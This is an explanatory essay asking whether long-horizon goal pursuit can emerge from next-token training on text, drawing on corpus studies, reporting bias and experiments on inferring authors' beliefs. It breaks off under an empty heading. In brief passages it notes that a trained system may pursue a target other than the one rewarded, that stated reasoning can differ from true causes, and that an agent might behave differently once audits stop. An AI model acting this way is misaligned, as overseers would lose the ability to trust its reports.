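# Can long-term goal-directed behaviour emerge from next-token training on text?

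## The argument that text cannot teach the pursuit of goals

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its makers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code. People also use language models as agents. They give the model a task and some tools, and the model acts, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes or gives up. Some of these tasks are long-horizon, meaning that they take many dependent steps, so an early choice can lead to success or failure much later.

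People disagree about how much of the ability to do such work comes from the text. People with goals wrote the corpus, and much of it is about people with goals, so a model might learn to pursue goals from it, just as it learns grammar and geography. The opposing argument is that most writing about goals reports what somebody wanted and what happened in the end, but skips the steps in between, which an agent would need to learn.

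### Next-token training

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Next-token training adjusts a model so that it gives higher probability to each next token, given the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training lowers is the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position t in the text. θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and q is the probability that the model, with those numbers, gave to the token that actually came next. A token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts θ slightly to reduce the loss.

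Predicting one token at a time loses no information about the probability of a whole text, because that probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Robertson (2020) used the product rule, known as the chain rule, to introduce language models in *GPT3*, a set of slides on OpenAI's model of that name.

Suppose the texts come from some true distribution p. The expected loss per token then splits in two:

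expected loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. D(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the correct probability of each possible next token after any passage the source could produce. The formula has no term for whether anyone in the text succeeded, so a story in which a business fails counts as much as one in which it thrives.

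### Running a predictor as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trained predictor is already a policy if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. To run it, a program gives the model a prompt, draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds the token to the prompt, and repeats the last two steps. A programmer can let the model act on things other than text by treating certain strings as commands. When the model produces one, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues.

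Conjecture, an AI safety company, published an essay that describes this loop and distinguishes the predictor from the characters in the text it generates. The essay compares the predictor to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a person with a goal, a person with the opposite goal, and a rock. The predictor is likewise a rule for continuing text, so a character may have a goal that the predictor does not.

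The subtitle of Robertson's slides, "Imitation Learning that Imitates Learning", suggests another way to see the same loop. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, collects pairs of situations and actions from an expert and trains a policy π to lower −Σ log π(action | situation). If the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, this is the next-token loss, apart from any averaging. The two procedures share their mathematics, so any difference between them must come from whose actions are in the data and what the data records about each situation.

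A base model has been trained only to predict the next token on a broad corpus of text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions, as an exam paper would. A trained agent has been through further stages, usually including reinforcement learning, which scores the results of the model's actions and makes the actions that led to better scores more likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the first stage as producing a predictor that can simulate many human, fictional and artificial personas, and the later stages as refining one of them, the Assistant, which users interact with.

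The later stages of training have grown in importance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that from 2020 to 2023 developers mainly scaled up models that learned from internet text, with "a tiny bit of other training on top", and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. This complicates the evidence, because the success of an agent that has had both kinds of training does not by itself show which kind was responsible.

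### What counts as pursuing a goal

Goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions that bring about an outcome, and changing them when circumstances change so that the outcome still comes about. This definition concerns only what a system does, so a system can meet it whether or not it feels a desire or explicitly represents its goal. Researchers can test for such behaviour by blocking the system's usual route to the outcome and observing whether it finds another.

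*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a forum essay, uses a similar notion. It describes wanting "in the behaviorist sense" as continuing to pursue a target when obstacles appear, and argues that a system good at hard, long tasks must behave this way because the obstacles are too varied to list beforehand. The essay adds that the system may pursue a different target from the one its training rewarded. For example, humans want good meals and admiring friends, and in the ancestral environment pursuing these led to having descendants.

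Some writers define agency more strictly. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a forum post about how people talk about advanced AI, reserves "full agency" for something that pursues goals and also chooses its own subgoals. It treats agency as a spectrum and gives a chess program a little, because the program can make winning moves but can do nothing else. The behavioural definition also allows for degrees. A thermostat meets it for one kind of disturbance, but long-horizon tasks depend on how wide a range of setbacks a system can handle, and for how long.

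Describing goals well is a different skill from pursuing them. Imagine a corpus of stories about people who want to start a business. When a bank turns them down, 70 per cent try another lender and 30 per cent give up. The predictor with the lowest possible loss gives "she gave up" a probability of 0.3. That describes the stories accurately, but a system that chose its actions by sampling from these predictions would abandon the goal at the first refusal 30 per cent of the time. If it faced ten refusals in a row and treated each independently, it would carry on through all of them about 3 per cent of the time. A good predictor would raise the probability of carrying on after each refusal, since someone who has carried on nine times will probably do so a tenth. A system that pursued the goal would look for an action that could still lead to an open business, however rare that action was in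 the stories.

Steps toward a goal are also judged differently in stories than in real life. "She found another lender" works in a story if the reader believes it, but a real borrower has to find a lender who will agree to the loan.

### One winter, written two ways

A story might contain the sentence "She spent the winter raising the money, and by spring the bakery was open." If the woman had kept a log, her entries for one week in mid-January might read as follows.

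| Day | What she knew | What she did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | She needs £40,000 by 28 February, when the landlord's offer lapses, and has £22,500. The bank has refused her the rest because she has no trading record. | Looked for lenders that do not ask for one. | Her credit union lends up to £10,000 to anyone with two months' membership. She joined in November, with a car loan in mind. |
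| Tuesday | The credit union wants a three-year forecast. Her flour price is a year old. | Asked the miller for a new price. | No answer. |
| Thursday | Still no answer, and the loan committee meets on the 26th. | Added a tenth to the old price and sent the forecast. Asked the seller of the oven to take £3,000 of the price after opening. | The seller agreed. She now needs £37,000. |
| Saturday | Even with the loan she would be £4,500 short. | Sold bread subscriptions at the market for £100 each, hoping for twenty. | Sold nine. She is £3,600 short. |

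On Sunday she wrote down what remained: find the £3,600, hold off paying for the oven until the loan comes through, and work out what to tell the landlord if the committee says no.

The sentence gives the goal, the outcome and the season. A reader can guess that she asked a bank at some point, but could not infer that a credit union was involved, or that something she did in November for another reason saved the plan in January. The log records each action alongside what she knew when she took it. It is a trajectory, a record of an agent's observations and actions in the order they occurred. It also records much more of her agent state than the sentence does. An agent state is what an agent knows, wants, intends, observes and has already done at the moment it chooses. The log is still incomplete, since it omits the lenders she considered and rejected.

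### The argument step by step

The case against learning to pursue goals from text alone has three premises and a conclusion.

1. *Corpora hold few long records of goal pursuit.* People seldom write down a project step by step while they are doing it, and those who do seldom publish the result. This is a claim about what happens to be in the collections, which somebody could in principle check by counting. The bakery log is text as well, and a corpus full of such logs would remove the premise.

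2. *Stories leave out agent state.* Novels, news reports, biographies and case studies contain goals in abundance, but they compress the middle. They also come from a narrator who usually knows the ending and picks the details that lead there, whereas on that Monday the woman had no idea which of her options would matter.

3. *Prediction teaches only what the data determine.* Suppose one woman had her loan in the first week of December and another had the January in the log. The same sentence fits both. A model can predict that sentence perfectly and have no grounds for preferring either history. More generally, two models that give the same probabilities after every passage in the corpus have the same loss, even if they would behave quite differently after passages that the corpus lacks.

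4. *So the long-term pursuit of goals, in any model that shows it, must come from elsewhere.* The candidates are something built into the system from the start, the software around the model, and agentic training, which uses records of action and environments where the model acts over many steps.

The argument depends on the word "determine", because a text can omit something and still determine it, as two angles of a triangle determine the third. The conclusion follows only if agent state is missing from the text and also cannot be inferred from the rest of the corpus, including the thousands of other texts about loans, landlords and ovens. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist, has made a similar reply, arguing that language models infer the beliefs and goals behind a text.

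Critics can also object that when several models fit the training data equally well, the design of the network and of the training procedure determines which one training produces. Anyone who accepts the argument must therefore assume that this design does not favour models that keep pursuing a goal in unfamiliar situations.

"Teach" is ambiguous as well, because a base model might have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. The usual comparison is with long reasoning. Telling a model to think step by step improved its answers early on, but long reasoning with dead ends and recoveries came later, with reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on about a thousand worked examples. A thousand examples is so few that pretraining had presumably supplied most of what was needed. Persistence at a goal could also be present in a base model but need further training to bring it out. Sceptics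 answer that the step-by-step prompt gave early evidence of reasoning, and that no equally simple prompt did the same for agency.

### Whose state is missing

People who make this argument sometimes say that text lacks the agent's "own state". This phrase can mean two things, and each requires a different remedy.

On one reading, the state belongs to the person in the text. The baker knew her balance, her deadline and the credit union's terms, but the sentence leaves them out. Writing doesn't have to omit such details. She could have published her log, a biographer could interview her, and a careful reader or model might reconstruct some of them.

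On the other reading, the state belongs to the model that will act. Suppose somebody gives a model an email account and asks it to raise the money for a bakery. Eleven minutes after writing to a bank, it has no reply, cannot visit the branch, and tends to get long sums wrong unless it uses a calculator. No text written before the model existed can record this state. A corpus may include plenty about language models in general, and even transcripts of older ones at work, but this model's particular abilities and past actions arise only after training has started, so better diaries would not supply them.

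A remark in *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, a forum discussion, is relevant to this second reading. The remark is that training a network to predict things mostly gives it intelligence, not agency. Unlimited training of this sort would eventually produce agency, according to the same remark, especially if the network predicted action sequences from previous versions of the same model. Those sequences would still describe a predecessor, but unlike novels, they would come from something with much the same tools and weaknesses as the model being trained.

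The premise about stories concerns only the first reading. Someone could reject it because they believe models reconstruct the baker's state well, and still think that a model needs experience of its own before it can act reliably.

### Two opposed statements

Two forum comments put the opposing positions in a compact form.

One commenter argues that a single human life does not contain enough examples of long projects to teach anyone how to carry them out. Human evolutionary history does, in this view, so people are born with an instinctive grasp of long-term goals, and later learning builds on it. Language models lack this instinct, or "prior". AI developers usually make up for a missing prior by training on an enormous dataset. The commenter accepts that this often works, but says that no good dataset of long-term agentic behaviour exists, so models have only the little they can learn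 from pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined. This goes further than the numbered argument because it holds that the later training stages are inadequate too. Critics of the claim about humans reply that people who do research projects well have usually done others of nearly the same length before, and that students who have only written three-paragraph essays tend to struggle with a long one.

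A commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology* argues the opposite, that language models show an enormous amount of agency. The commenter was replying to someone who had said that the models show a surprising lack of agency for something so intelligent, and that alignment theorists had failed to predict this. The reply says that the models' agency should surprise nobody, because they are reinforcement learning agents "trained offline on data solely from agents". "Offline" here means learning from a fixed record of what others did, without acting oneself, a method the commenter calls behavioural cloning.

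If that is right, the corpus contains plenty of behaviour, because every sentence in it is something an agent did. The sentence about the bakery describes the baker's actions, but it also records an action by its writer, who had a purpose and a reader in mind.

The commenter also cited as evidence that models write plans without being asked to and can usefully control robots with no extra training. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening its models to outside programmers, somebody had connected one to a command line and tried to make it run on its own. Live internet access, plugins and companies devoted to the idea followed.

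The first participant was not persuaded and repeated that there was a sizable gap that people had not predicted. The post's author took a middle position, agreeing that language models were then "marvelously non-agentic" but expecting that to change with "even a little bit of time and human effort".

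## What written text keeps and leaves out

The argument's first premise is that corpora contain few long records of people pursuing goals. Two counts of web text come close to testing this. One sorts pages by document type, and the other looks for step-by-step procedures.

### Counting documents and procedures

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial and product page. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open research on language models relies on. They used language models to label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels to sort the rest.

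Developers often filter such a corpus for quality before training, which changes its mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score well for educational value. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of text in some formats where people might describe what they did.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
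|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Audio transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Fiction makes up very little of the web, though developers may add books from elsewhere. Personal blogs are the largest format, but that label could cover a two-year account of restoring a boat or a page of opinions about a film. There is no format for diaries or work logs, which suggests that they are uncommon, because Wettig and colleagues wanted every category to have a reasonable presence in the corpus. It doesn't show how uncommon they are.

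In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew about 250,000 segments at random from Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and used a language model to pick out those that describe procedures with several steps. Around 14 per cent of the segments sampled contained explicit multi-step workflows.

They told the model to count only operations with an app, a website, a computer or some other machine. A baker's search for a loan would mostly not count, so the share of text with procedures of any kind is probably higher. But quality filters can favour instructions, as FineWeb-Edu's does by nearly doubling the share of tutorials, so the unfiltered web may have fewer. The 14 per cent is compatible with the much lower figure for tutorials because each page gets only one format label, and a procedure can appear in a blog post or on a product page.

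One segment in seven is a lot, so the premise would be false if it meant that text seldom explains how to do something in several steps.

### Why a workflow is not a trajectory

Xu and colleagues define a trajectory for an agent that uses tools as

T = {s, (u₁, a₁, o₁), …, (uₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

Here s is a set of rules the agent receives at the start. At each turn t, uₜ is the user's request, aₜ is the agent's reply or tool command, and oₜ is the tool's output. A workflow gives something like a₁, a₂, a₃ but leaves out the tool outputs. Xu and colleagues accept that web text contains no explicit trajectories of this kind, and their method uses a language model to write the missing parts.

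Suppose the instructions on a shop's help page are to open the list of orders, choose an order and press "Cancel". When a customer tries this, the order may have already left the warehouse, and the button may now be for returning it instead. The help page covers only the case where every step works. It also doesn't describe the screen, because the customer is looking at it.

A program that does the same job needs that information in its input. At every step, the agent in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) receives the task, the address of the current page, a structured list of everything on the page, its own earlier actions and reasoning, and the tabs it has open. The help page contains the task and the names of two or three buttons.

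*Work Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar comparison for software. Ordinary project data can link a reported fault to the files edited to fix it, whereas an agent's trajectory also includes tool outputs and the failed attempts before the fix.

Some instructions give an action for each of several possible observations. A repair guide, for example, can list what to do if a light is red, green or off. Such instructions form a small policy, and they cover cases that a record of one repair would leave out.

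Trajectories also have limits. *Go-Browse* (2025), which describes a way to collect data for web agents, argues that a tutorial on cancelling an Amazon order is unlikely to help an agent on the many other sites it may have to use, and that the same is true of a human demonstration. The demonstration does contain observations, but only of Amazon.

### Skipped time

A story can cover a winter in a sentence or an afternoon in a chapter. In *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes*, the literary scholar Underwood (2018) estimated how much time novels narrate in about 250 words. Underwood and two graduate students divided ninety novels from nearly three centuries among themselves and assessed sixteen passages from each. The average time narrated fell from several days in the early eighteenth century to about thirty minutes by the twentieth.

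Later work supports both the trend and the measure. Greg Yauney, Underwood and David Mimno trained a program to estimate how much time passes in a passage from word counts alone. Its estimates agreed only weakly with those of human readers on single passages (a correlation of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement), but across thousands of books they showed the same downward trend. In *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction*, Underwood (2023) then had GPT-4 estimate the time for 121 of the original passages. Its estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.68, compared with 0.74 between two human readers.

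A 250-word passage takes about a minute to read, so the average modern one compresses time about thirtyfold and the average early one several thousandfold. Some stories therefore compress the middle much more than others. Biography, which is closer than fiction to a record of somebody's real projects, may compress it most. Underwood found no sign that the pace of biography had slowed as that of novels did, although the sample of biographies was small.

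The thirty-minute figure is also an average of logarithms, so a few passages that cover months barely change it. Novels commonly span twenty or thirty years, and much of that time must pass in those few passages. Gaps in time were rare in Underwood's sample. Novelists mostly summarise the periods they don't write as scenes, as the sentence about the bakery does.

In Underwood's data, slow narration was associated with dialogue and, more strongly, with concrete physical description, so slower pages do not necessarily tell us more about a character's plans. A reader may learn what two people said in a kitchen and what was on the table, and still not know why one of them wants to sell the house. Novels also rarely mention clock time, though it matters to anyone working to a deadline. *What time is it?* (2020), an attempt to track the time of day through novels, found about 6,000 books that never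 mention an hour.

### Routine steps

People rarely write down what they expect their readers to know. This creates a mismatch between text and the world, which researchers call reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two examples from a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme, who studied the effect in internet text. Writers may seldom mention that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

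*The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured the bias for colour. In large collections of text, writers mentioned a thing's colour less often if it had one typical colour than if it came in several. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) similarly argues that how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens.

These papers deal with colours and events, but it seems safe to infer that the steps of a project follow the same pattern. Someone who writes "I applied for the loan online" will not mention resetting a forgotten password, though an agent making the application cannot skip that step.

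A model may still learn what most writers leave out. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated the reporting bias in their training text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from language alone. Common knowledge is usually written down somewhere. For example, the loan story omits the password, but thousands of help pages explain how to reset one.

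### Failed attempts

Written text often leaves out failures because people prefer to publish what worked. *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) treats the habit of publishing only successful experiments as a form of reporting bias. Proofs and recipes, for example, rarely include the failed attempts that came before them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the code written by AI agents is missing from finished projects. The paper draws on almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, together with the code the programmers finally saved. Only about 59 per cent of the agents' code survived into the saved version. In about half of all turns, the programmers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it. The finished project contains neither those exchanges nor the discarded code.

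Some texts do record failure, such as newspaper reports of bankruptcies and forum posts about something that has broken. These texts tend to describe either the final failure of a whole project or a single fault without the project around it. They seldom show a setback partway through a project that then continued.

More text from the same sources would not correct the proportions of success and failure. If 95 per cent of published accounts of a task describe success but only 50 per cent of attempts succeed, ten times as many accounts will still show 95 per cent. The added text would contain more failures, so a model could learn more about how people respond to them, but it would still underestimate how often they happen.

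### What the agent saw, and why it chose as it did

Stories leave out most of what an agent has to learn to ignore, because narrators choose details with the ending in mind. If a letter from the landlord appears in chapter two, the lease will usually cause trouble later. The person who received that letter also had a pile of others, which the story doesn't mention.

Memoirs, court judgments and the minutes of meetings give many of the reasons behind decisions. But the writer of a memoir knows how the choice turned out, and may remember better reasons than the ones they acted on. The options that people considered and dropped are the most likely to be missing from these records.

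Software clearly shows how much a finished record can leave out. A coding agent usually completes a task by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to a project with a short description. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists what the pull request omits: the files the agent read before editing, the commands it ran, whether it tested its work, and what it did when the tests failed.

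### Texts that do record agent state

Several ordinary kinds of writing keep part of what stories lose.

| Kind of text | What it keeps | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | What the writer hoped and believed that day, before the outcome | Small actions, and anything the writer took for granted |
| Laboratory notebook | Observations, attempts and failures, in order | Ideas that the writer never tried |
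| Troubleshooting thread | Error messages, attempted fixes and their results | The larger project, and often the ending |
| Version history | Every saved change, often with a reason | Work that the author threw away before saving |
| Game commentary | The situation before each move, and reasons for the move | The player's own thoughts, if somebody else is commenting |
| Think-aloud transcript | Thoughts during the task, including dead ends | Choices too quick or habitual to put into words |

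Michael Faraday's laboratory diary for 1849 records a series of failed attempts to find a connection between gravity and electricity. A text can also omit the situation without losing any information about it. A list of chess moves never describes the board, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole position before every move.

These texts are a small part of the web, but even a small share of a training corpus contains a lot of writing. Question-and-answer forums make up 0.8 per cent of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, or 1.6 billion tokens. One person reading eight hours a day would take roughly 27 years to read that much.

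Length is a bigger difficulty, because text that covers a long period in detail is much harder to find. A think-aloud session or a troubleshooting thread can be very detailed, but the session might last an hour and the thread a few days. A diary can follow a project for years, but at a paragraph a day. The premise is strongest as a claim about text that is both long and detailed. Version histories of large software projects probably come closest, since they can run for decades and include every saved change, although they leave out work that nobody saved.

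### Agents' own logs

AI agents now produce such records as a by-product of their work, and some are public. Richards and colleagues gathered 635,886 sessions from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The logs contain 75.6 million entries, including prompts, the agents' reasoning text, their commands and the results. Some sessions ended in an error, and some produced changes that the project never accepted. Baumann and colleagues' collection is smaller and covers only programmers who chose to install a logging tool. Richards and colleagues say this biases the collection towards successful work.

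It is less clear how much of this reaches a web corpus. The sessions in *AgentLogs* come from only 2.18 per cent of the public projects the researchers checked. GitHub's web pages show only shortened logs, and the researchers had to use an undocumented interface to collect the full ones, which an ordinary web crawler might well miss. But anyone can now download the dataset, so a developer could deliberately add it to a corpus. The supply of sessions has also fallen, from a peak of about 3,000 a day in April 2026 to about 840 by September.

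Broader counts don't show how much text records what agents did. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. That figure includes pages such as AI-edited restaurant menus as well as anything an agent logged. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects for files of standing instructions to coding agents, and analysed 5,998 sets of them. Those files set out what people want from an agent and which rules it should follow, but they don't record what any agent did.

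Most of the logged work is also fairly short, and nearly all of it is programming. Sessions in *AgentLogs* average about 46 commands, and tasks average fewer than two sessions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), an account of training a model for command-line work, still describes suitable trajectories as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks and environments.

### Rare or absent

Some of what written text leaves out is recorded rarely, some is never recorded, and some is a mix of both. A larger corpus will contain more examples of something that one text in ten thousand records, and a developer can also search for those examples and give them extra weight. But a larger corpus of the same kind will not help with something that no text records.

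Text rarely covers the weeks that novels skip. More novels would not supply them, but diaries and logs cover similar weeks in other people's lives. Failed attempts are also rare in text, and they appear in the wrong proportions.

Most routine steps are rarely mentioned in text, but somebody has usually written them down in a guide for beginners, and only a few are missing entirely. For example, bakers can describe at length how dough feels when it is ready, but a reader who has never touched dough won't be able to recognise the feeling from the description.

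Some of what the agent could see is likewise rare in text rather than absent. On a computer, for example, software can save the whole screen as text at every step, and such records are becoming more common. But a shopkeeper's view of a customer's face is mostly absent from text, and a camera would preserve it better than more writing would.

People often write down their reasons for a choice afterwards, but rarely while making it. Their text may also omit the causes of the choice, since people cannot always say why they did something. An agent's reasoning text has the same weakness, because the stated reason can differ from what caused the model's action.

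Written text most clearly leaves out the state of the model that will eventually act, because that model does not yet exist when people write the corpus. Logs from earlier models narrow this gap. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 4.5 and 4.6, account for about 43 per cent of the sessions in *AgentLogs*, and a later model trained on those sessions would learn a good deal about how a fairly similar system behaves.

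## Inferring goals and plans from text alone

Writers seldom state what they know and want, but a model can still learn something about both from their text, because what people write depends on them. Suppose a tenant's letter opens by praising the building and apologising for a late payment. The next paragraph will probably ask for something. A model that has inferred what the tenant wants will give "I wondered whether" a higher probability than one that has only identified the topic, and next-token training favours the higher probability.

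The tenant's state is a latent variable, something that shaped the text but is not recorded in it. If z stands for that state, the correct prediction is an average over the states the tenant could be in:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(z | text so far) · p(next token | z, text so far)

The first factor is the probability of each state, given what the tenant has already written. The second is the probability that somebody in that state writes a particular token next. The loss depends only on the left-hand side, so a model could produce the right probabilities without representing the tenant's state, for example by memorising which phrases tend to follow which. Experiments are needed to determine whether models infer such states.

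### Beliefs, desires, intentions, utterances

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, sets out how text might come to depend on its writer's state. A person has beliefs B about how the world is and desires D about how it should be. These lead to an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(agent)
I ~ p(intention | B, D)
U ~ p(utterance | I)

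The sign ~ means "drawn from". A training corpus contains only the utterances.

Andreas claims that models trained on text sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote a text, and of people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations then shape what the model writes, much as a person's mental state shapes what they write. The second claim needs its own evidence, because a network can contain information that never affects its output.

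A model infers an author's beliefs as it generates text, rather than starting with a particular author. In one of Andreas's examples, a model completing a sentence about the best evidence concerning rutabagas happens to produce the word "sentient". To be plausible, the rest of the text must then fit an author who believes that rutabagas are sentient. When a model takes actions, treating its own output as evidence in this way can mislead it, an error known as self-delusion.

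### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas tested both claims on an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. An article is a list of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, on 10,000 of these articles.

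Such a model lowers its loss by identifying the author. Suppose A and B contain n statements each, with no overlap. All 2n statements are equally common across the encyclopedia, so a model that ignores authorship should give each one a probability of 1/(2n). A model that has identified an article as A-type can give each A statement a probability of 1/n. Doubling the probability lowers the loss by about 0.69 on every remaining statement.

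The network learned to identify the author. A linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98 per cent accuracy on new articles. That may be the highest accuracy possible. If the sets are equal in size and do not overlap, and each statement is one token, an O-type author will pick all five statements from the same set about once in 16 articles. Those articles, about 2 per cent of the total, look just like the work of an A-type or B-type author.

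Andreas then set the network's starting state to its average state on A-type articles. The network produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time and O-type statements the rest of the time. Nobody had trained it to respond to this kind of control, so the result supports the second claim as well as the first.

Inferring an author's state from real text is much harder. The toy world has three kinds of author with fixed lists of beliefs, and every statement directly reveals something its author believes. Real writers skip what they think is obvious, and some of them lie. A toy author's state also stays the same from the first statement to the tenth, while the baker's changed with almost every entry in her log. The largest difference is that the toy authors have no goals. They list facts at random, so the experiment only tests whether a network can infer beliefs, not desires or plans.

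### Evidence from real text

For real text, Andreas drew on earlier experiments. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

In 2021 Li, Nye and Andreas studied language models on text adventure games and laboratory protocols. When they edited a model's internal representation so that a full beaker was represented as empty, the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out. The games and protocols alternate between observations and actions, so they are closer to trajectories than most web text is.

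Andreas's example about desires is weaker. In 2022 Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. Models gave truthful answers about 38 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, and under 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories. The models may have inferred that the professor wanted to tell the truth, or only matched the style of a reliable source.

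None of these experiments follows one person's goal through a series of decisions. *SAGA* (Vallurupalli, Erk and Ferraro, 2024) comes closer, using five-sentence stories. Crowd workers read a story and wrote down the goal that best explained a character's actions, whether the character achieved it, and what the character would probably do next. They then did the same for slightly changed versions of the stories. The goal still applied to the changed version about 90 per cent of the time, but the share of goals achieved fell from 71 to 47 per cent. A model that recognised the type of story but missed the changed detail would often get the goal right and the outcome wrong.

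Vallurupalli and colleagues found that models up to GPT-4 had some of this knowledge but struggled to identify the intent behind a set of actions. Smaller models fine-tuned on the workers' answers could match or beat larger ones. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so they may not struggle with this. The stories are also easy in one respect, because a character in a five-sentence story takes only a few actions.

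### States that text cannot tell apart

Inference from text has a limit that a better model cannot remove. If two states lead to the same text with the same probability, Bayes' rule gives

p(z₁ | text) / p(z₂ | text) = p(z₁) / p(z₂)

In other words, reading the text leaves their relative probability exactly where it was before.

Two village club treasurers might both publish full accounts every quarter, one because he wants members to know where their money goes and the other because he wants to pass the annual audit. While the audits continue, they write the same reports, so a model can predict those reports equally well if it treats the two as the same person. If the clubs dropped their audits, the first would keep publishing and the second might stop. Texts about other treasurers could show how common each motive is, which would improve the model's guess about either treasurer's motive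 but leave it uncertain.

This hardly matters for a model that only predicts the reports. But an agent built from that model could be put in charge of a club's accounts with no audit, and it might behave like either treasurer.

Andreas acknowledges that models trained to learn latent variables without labels often settle on wrong values, partly because the data does not determine the right ones. He suggests adding some documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals, and notes that in research on learning grammar from text, even tens of annotated examples made a dramatic difference.

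A model trained to predict the next token can also represent a state poorly when the next token doesn't depend on it, even if the text determines that state. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* using Othello, a board game in which the list of moves determines the whole position. They trained a model on lists of moves from random games, then tried to recover the board using probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes were more accurate on squares that affected the next legal moves than on squares that didn't, although they beat chance on both. A model may likewise represent a character's long-term aim poorly, because the aim makes little difference to most of the individual words in a story.

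### Preparing for later words

Inferring somebody else's plan from text is different from making one. A model that writes text could do some planning of its own by working out what comes later in a passage before writing it.

Next-token training can indirectly reward work done at one token that only becomes useful at later ones, because the model can reuse the internal activity it produced at earlier tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. It contrasts pre-caching with a simpler explanation, "breadcrumbs", in which the information that helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too.

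To separate the two, the researchers trained some models "myopically", by blocking the training signal from errors at later tokens back to earlier positions. A myopic model can still read its earlier activity, but training doesn't reward it for preparing information there for later use. On an artificial task designed to require such preparation, called pre-caching, myopic models did far worse than ordinary ones. On ordinary text the difference was small. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

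Rofin and colleagues have since found a wider gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The models needed pre-caching to write coherent stories but could learn simple syntax without it. But such preparation need not be a plan. A model may record at one position which word came just before, because a later computation needs that information. In Gemma 2, a Google model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features most useful for guessing later tokens were mainly those that also helped with the next token, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts.

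Both sets of models were trained on passages of 64 tokens, or about fifty words, so they could not have revealed a plan even a page long.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

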